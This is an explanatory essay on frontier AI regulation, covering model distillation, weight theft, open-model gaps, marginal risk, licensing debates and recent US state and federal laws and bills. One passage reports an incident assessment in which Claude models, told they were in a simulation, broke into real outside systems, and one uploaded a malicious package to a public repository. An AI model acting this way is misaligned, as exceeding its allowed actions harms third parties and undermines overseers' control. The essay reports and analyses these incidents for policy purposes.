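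Companies have since reported distillation on a far larger scale. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These accusations come from competitors and do not establish how much the outputs improved the other companies' models. They suggest, however, that keeping weights on a server is only partial protection, because other developers can copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers. Account checks and monitoring, which limit misuse, also make this kind of copying harder.

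A model can be stolen before anyone outside the company has used it. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI infrastructure. Ding took information about the chips and software that train and run models, rather than a model's weights, but the case shows how an employee can get valuable AI files out of a company. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

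### How far open models trail closed ones

Anderljung and colleagues estimated in 2023 that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on newly announced results within one or two years. Recent gaps are shorter. When the AI Security Institute compared leading open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks, two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as frontier closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The International AI Safety Report's November 2025 update put the general gap at less than a year.

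Closed developers also have similar capabilities. Amodei wrote in his November essay, as Lotz reports, that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A company that holds back a dangerous model therefore gains time, but it can't count on the capability staying rare for long.

Defenders can use that time. Anderljung and colleagues compare holding back a frontier model to how security researchers keep a software flaw secret until its maker can repair it. Project Glasswing followed the same logic. If open models had matched Mythos Preview as quickly as AISI's figures suggest, the software maintainers in the programme would have had until between August and November 2026 to make repairs. A model unusually far ahead of the trend might take longer to match, but many organisations need months to install repairs.

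### How much danger an open model adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, which is the danger they add beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. If a model explains how to grow a pathogen but a library book explains it equally well, restricting the model may give up its benefits for little gain in safety.

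Their method begins with a specific threat. The analyst estimates how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences cope, then looks for evidence that an open model makes it worse. The analyst must also consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and state any assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that many studies of misuse left out some of these steps, and that the available research was not enough to establish the marginal risk in many areas. In their worked examples, the marginal risk was low for the automated discovery of software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

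The 2023 paper already contains a very similar test. It counts a capability as dangerous only if the model significantly adds to the risk, after taking society's defences into account. Anderljung and colleagues call open release potentially "an important public good", because it lowers the cost of using advanced AI and lets academics study larger models than they otherwise could, which helps the public hold developers to account. They argue for restricting only frontier models, until developers can demonstrate that deployment is safe.

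The two groups differ more over what to do when evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues want evidence of added harm before concluding that open models deserve special restrictions. Anderljung and colleagues are concerned with future models, whose added harm nobody can measure yet, and with releases that the developer can't reverse. Waiting for evidence is sensible when a mistake is limited or correctable, as it may be with a model that writes slightly better spam, but it is much harder to defend for a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

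The result of a marginal test also depends heavily on its baseline. Suppose ten successive open models each make a certain attack 10% more likely to succeed than the one before. Together they multiply the attacker's chance of success by about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰), but an assessor who compares each model only with its predecessor will miss most of that increase. An assessor who keeps using an old baseline after defences have improved will overestimate the danger of a new model.

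For cyberattacks, the low marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 is no longer a safe assumption. The open models of that time were far weaker than those AISI has since tested, and the closed models that now provide the baseline have filters and monitoring that a downloaded model lacks. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warned that open-weight models raise concerns about "uncontrolled harms". It listed the need for stronger safeguards for "irreversible release" among the gaps in regulation.

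## The proposed rules, the objections to them, and what has become law

Anderljung and colleagues had tried to fill this gap three years before the MPs described it. They proposed a process for writing safety standards, ways for regulators to find out what developers are doing, and a means of making developers comply.

"Frontier AI Regulation" says governments could immediately start developing safety standards and ways to see what AI companies are doing. Companies, academics and consumer groups would write the standards together, and regulators might later make them compulsory. A regulator could get information by requiring reports, sending in auditors or protecting employees who disclose a danger. It would also have to guard that information, since a detailed file on a dangerous model would help a thief.

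Compliance is the most disputed part of the proposal. Under self-certification, companies promise to follow a standard, and an outside body may confirm that they do. *Frontier AI Regulation* describes this as useful preparation for formal rules but probably insufficient. A supervisory authority could publicly name companies that break a rule, fine them or bar them from the market, but only after the violation. Under licensing, a company needs permission before it acts. The paper discusses a licence to deploy a model, as for new medicines, and possibly one to develop it, for which it cites US rules on experimental aircraft and dangerous pathogens. It suggests that licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive.

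### What developers would have to do

The proposed standards apply to a model from training to use. The developer tests it for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its user or developer intends. Outside experts then examine the model, with enough access, time and money to do it properly, because a shallow audit gives false reassurance. The results determine how the developer may deploy the model. After release, the developer repeats a lighter version of the assessment, perhaps every three months.

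To connect test results with deployment, the authors sketch four levels of risk.

| Result of the assessment | The authors' example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that summarises scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Limits on who gets the weights, and close monitoring for perhaps 12 months |
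| Some severe risks, some safe uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would evade them | Strong safeguards, such as identity checks and limits on fine-tuning |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No deployment; the developer secures the model and considers deleting it |

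Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview, which is what the paper suggests for a model with some safe uses, although no law required it. The suggested 12 months of monitoring now looks long, since open-weight models have lately matched closed ones on cyber tasks within 4 to 7 months. An equivalent model might be free to download before a regulator declared the original safe or dangerous.

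For frontier models, the authors also suggest avoiding large jumps in capability. A rule could limit the compute for the next training run to some multiple of the amount used to train the largest model already known to be safe.

### Which models, or which companies?

The 2023 paper's appendix suggests 10²⁶ FLOP as a possible threshold of training compute. A run of that size would have cost roughly $100 million or more in 2023. The 100-billion-weight model in the earlier example would need about an eightieth of that compute. A developer can calculate a run's compute from its plans. A company that can afford a run at the threshold can probably also afford to comply.

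The paper acknowledges that the threshold's main weakness is that better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute each year. If efficiency doubles annually, then after three years a developer can match the original 10²⁶ FLOP model with 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the threshold. The paper suggests lowering the threshold by a formula, much as governments adjust sums of money for inflation. It also identifies a loophole, in which one company publishes a model just under the threshold and another trains it further until it passes. Light requirements on the open release of models with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute might close this loophole.

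Lowering the training-compute threshold would not solve the problem that Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, and a smaller version called o1-mini. O1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A training threshold also leaves out the compute that such models use while they reason, which adds to their ability. Developers could also disagree about whether to count compute spent generating synthetic training data, or on a run that failed and had to restart.

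Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than models, for instance any company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. US law regulates many financial firms this way because their products change quickly and a failure anywhere in the firm can make a safe product risky. A rule for companies can also cover dangers that no test of a model would reveal, such as poor protection of a secret training method. And it removes a bad incentive, since a developer could escape a law that covered only models with known dangerous properties by not looking for those properties.

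A spending threshold can miss a small firm that fine-tunes downloaded or stolen weights, because the firm may spend very little and still have a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for a mixed approach, in which a model's properties bring a company under the law and the duties then cover everything risky that the company does.

### Why a model is hard to license like a drug

Licensing proposals often use the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their example. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what makes drug approval work. The regulator requires tests and can refuse a drug based on the results. Each power strengthens the other, because a company that needs approval has a reason to test more. A drug company also expects to seek approval for its next product, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator.

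This arrangement depends on conditions that mostly don't hold for frontier AI. A drug is a particular molecule, but a model's risks can change when someone fine-tunes it or builds new software around it, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product. Drug regulators know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur. Nobody has a comparable list for AI, let alone the probabilities. A rejected model is also more dangerous to keep than a rejected drug, because someone can steal the model and run it.

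The record of drug regulation after approval is also discouraging. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. Anderljung and colleagues rely heavily on checks after release, which AI developers would have to repeat much more often than drug companies do.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out licensing. Large training runs need large data centres, so the companies that supply the computing power may be able to detect them, and better tests could make licensing more suitable for AI. But their analysis makes it hard to defend a licence based on a single decision before release.

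### Falling costs and concentrated power

A licensing requirement does not stop people who ignore it. In June 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that falling costs would soon create too many developers for a regulator to control. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to the same standard fell by a factor of 44. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $2.3 million seven years later. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, had cost under $1 million to train. By their figures, training used 384 processors for 60 days, which would cost about $0.8 million at the lowest hourly price they quote and $2.3 million at the highest, although bulk buyers pay less.

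The 2023 paper's assumption that frontier models would stay expensive has held so far for the most advanced ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost in 2025 at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and counted only five to ten developers of such models in the United States. But any particular capability gets cheaper over time, even as the best models get more expensive. Regulators can therefore supervise the leading developers, but this won't stop others from gaining the same capabilities for long. Kapoor and Narayanan thought licensing would delay that by a few years at most, and the recent gap between open and closed models suggests the delay would be only months.

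Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, had seen the 2023 paper before publication. Four days after it appeared, he argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) that licensing could make society less safe. He reasoned that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee it for a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore keep the weights from the public and allow only a restricted service. People inside the licensed companies would then have far more powerful tools than anyone else, including the regulator. The rules would be unnecessary unless AI became powerful enough to justify them, and in that case rivals and criminals would have every reason to steal the weights, while the public would have no equal means of defence.

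The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" concedes much of this, listing centralised power, abuse by governments and regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its own regulator, among the possible effects of its proposals. It suggests some remedies, such as action against companies that abuse their dominance, public support for access to low-risk systems, and a waiting period before regulators may work for companies they supervised. It gives little detail on these remedies, so a government that adopted licensing would have to work them out.

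Howard's two cases leave out the one that most concerns Anderljung and colleagues, in which a model might help a few people cause a pandemic without being powerful enough to let its owner dominate society. Wide access would then help defenders only if they could act faster than attackers who got the model on the same day. Howard points to open-source software, where many people can find and repair flaws, but no one can immunize a population that quickly. His worry about power is harder to answer. Anthropic could give defenders a head start through Project Glasswing because it controlled the weights, but that control also let a private company decide who would be protected first.

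### Do harmful tests count as use?

Howard also argued that developing a model is not harmful, because a model cannot cause harm until someone uses it. He therefore thought the law should regulate how models are used, and that companies should disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He wanted developers to consider ethics, but saw no need to ensure safety during development.

Events in 2026 made this distinction harder to maintain. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had acted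 recklessly and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

The incidents are consistent with Howard's premise, because testing a model is a way of using it. But his conclusion fails, because the developer was using the model in its own work, and a rule that covered only customers or sensitive industries would not have applied. He could widen his rule to cover anyone who runs a capable model with network access, but that would impose safety duties on developers before release, which he opposed. The incidents are weaker evidence for licensing, because a simple duty to check that a test environment is sealed off might have prevented them, and a licensed company can also make a configuration error.

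Howell (2026) continues the wider argument for rules on use in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, arguing that managing risks in the industries that apply AI is as important as managing those of frontier models. Anderljung and colleagues would mostly agree, since they wanted rules for both.

### Too timid for some readers

Other readers, who feared that advanced AI might kill everyone, thought the 2023 paper far too weak. They complained that it recommended licensing half-heartedly and did not explain when a developer should stop a training run. One footnote gives the example of a company that repeatedly releases models that help cybercriminals cause billions of dollars of damage, and ignores a regulator's explicit instructions, as a breach bad enough to justify shutting the company out of the market. Someone worried about extinction would think a regulator that waits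 for repeated breaches acts too late.

Anderljung largely agreed. Speaking for himself, he said something like licensing would be necessary for deployment, and ideally for training particularly risky models. Cloud companies might have to check that a customer had a licence before selling it a very large amount of compute. He defended the milder text as necessary to get authors from many organisations to agree, though he also worried about imposing rules while the safety requirements were so undeveloped. Justin Bullock, a co-author, replied that no regulator achieves perfect compliance and that the models of the time did not require it. He wanted a normal regulatory process in place before much more dangerous models arrived.

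The paper records what a broad group would accept in 2023, and at least one of its lead authors wanted it to go further.

### What has become law

In 2024 California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and it would have let the state sue them for damages. Later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which Tran (2025) describes in *Governing Frontier AI* as the first US state law aimed specifically at advanced AI. New York and Illinois followed with laws of their own.

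| Law or order | Safety standards | Visibility | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks; a voluntary code explains how | Technical documents and reports of serious incidents | Fines, and the power to order a model off the market |
| California, SB 53 | Large developers write and publish their own safety frameworks | Incident reports; whistleblower protection | Civil penalties |
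| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Incident reports | Civil penalties |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | Incident reports; stronger whistleblower protection | Independent audits |
| US executive order 14110 of 2023 | Guidance from federal agencies | Reports of test results for powerful models | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |

So the most progress has been on visibility, and none of these laws requires a licence. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the 2023 paper. California's law covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and adds duties for those with annual revenue over $500 million. Illinois goes furthest in checking what companies report. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that neither California nor New York requires independent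 audits.

The state laws let companies decide much of what the standards contain. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Anderljung and colleagues also worried about fixing rules too early. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies disagree. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) cited that summer's AI incidents and asked Congress to let the government, rather than the companies, set binding standards. Both sides have a point, but a company that writes its own framework can write a weak one and fully comply with it.

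KPMG (2026) warns that some state laws could face a federal challenge under a later executive order, but adds that they might instead become a national standard in practice.

### Approval without a licensing law

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that invited developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The scheme was voluntary and gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The administration completed the detailed framework in August but had not released it in September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports.

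By October, observers were describing a stronger arrangement. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system and points out that the public does not know which models it covers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also treats approval before release as the administration's current approach. It reports that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

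The June order cannot be the legal basis for compulsory approval if it gives officials no power to block a launch. They would need another law or the companies' consent, and outsiders cannot tell which they rely on because the framework is unpublished. The government does have leverage. Its directive on foreign access that same month led Anthropic to disable two models for everyone. But Anderljung and colleagues recommended setting public standards before strict enforcement, and approval under secret terms reverses that sequence. Secret terms also make the abuse of government power that they warned about harder to detect.

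### The bills in Congress

Eleven AI bills in Congress had passed committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In July, *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) described the original FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, as a possible first comprehensive federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since produced a revised version, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, has not formally joined it.

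Hashim and colleagues compare the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The three proposals differ in how much the government would decide. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards and would rely on independent organisations to check models. MONITOR would also use independent organisations but would require approval before each advanced model is released, which makes it the closest to the deployment licence in the 2023 paper. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use. Developers would have to meet government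 standards and would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which could cover incidents like those in Anthropic's tests.

The SAFE AI Act would let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow, which goes beyond the 2023 paper's advice against large jumps in capability. The regulator could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.
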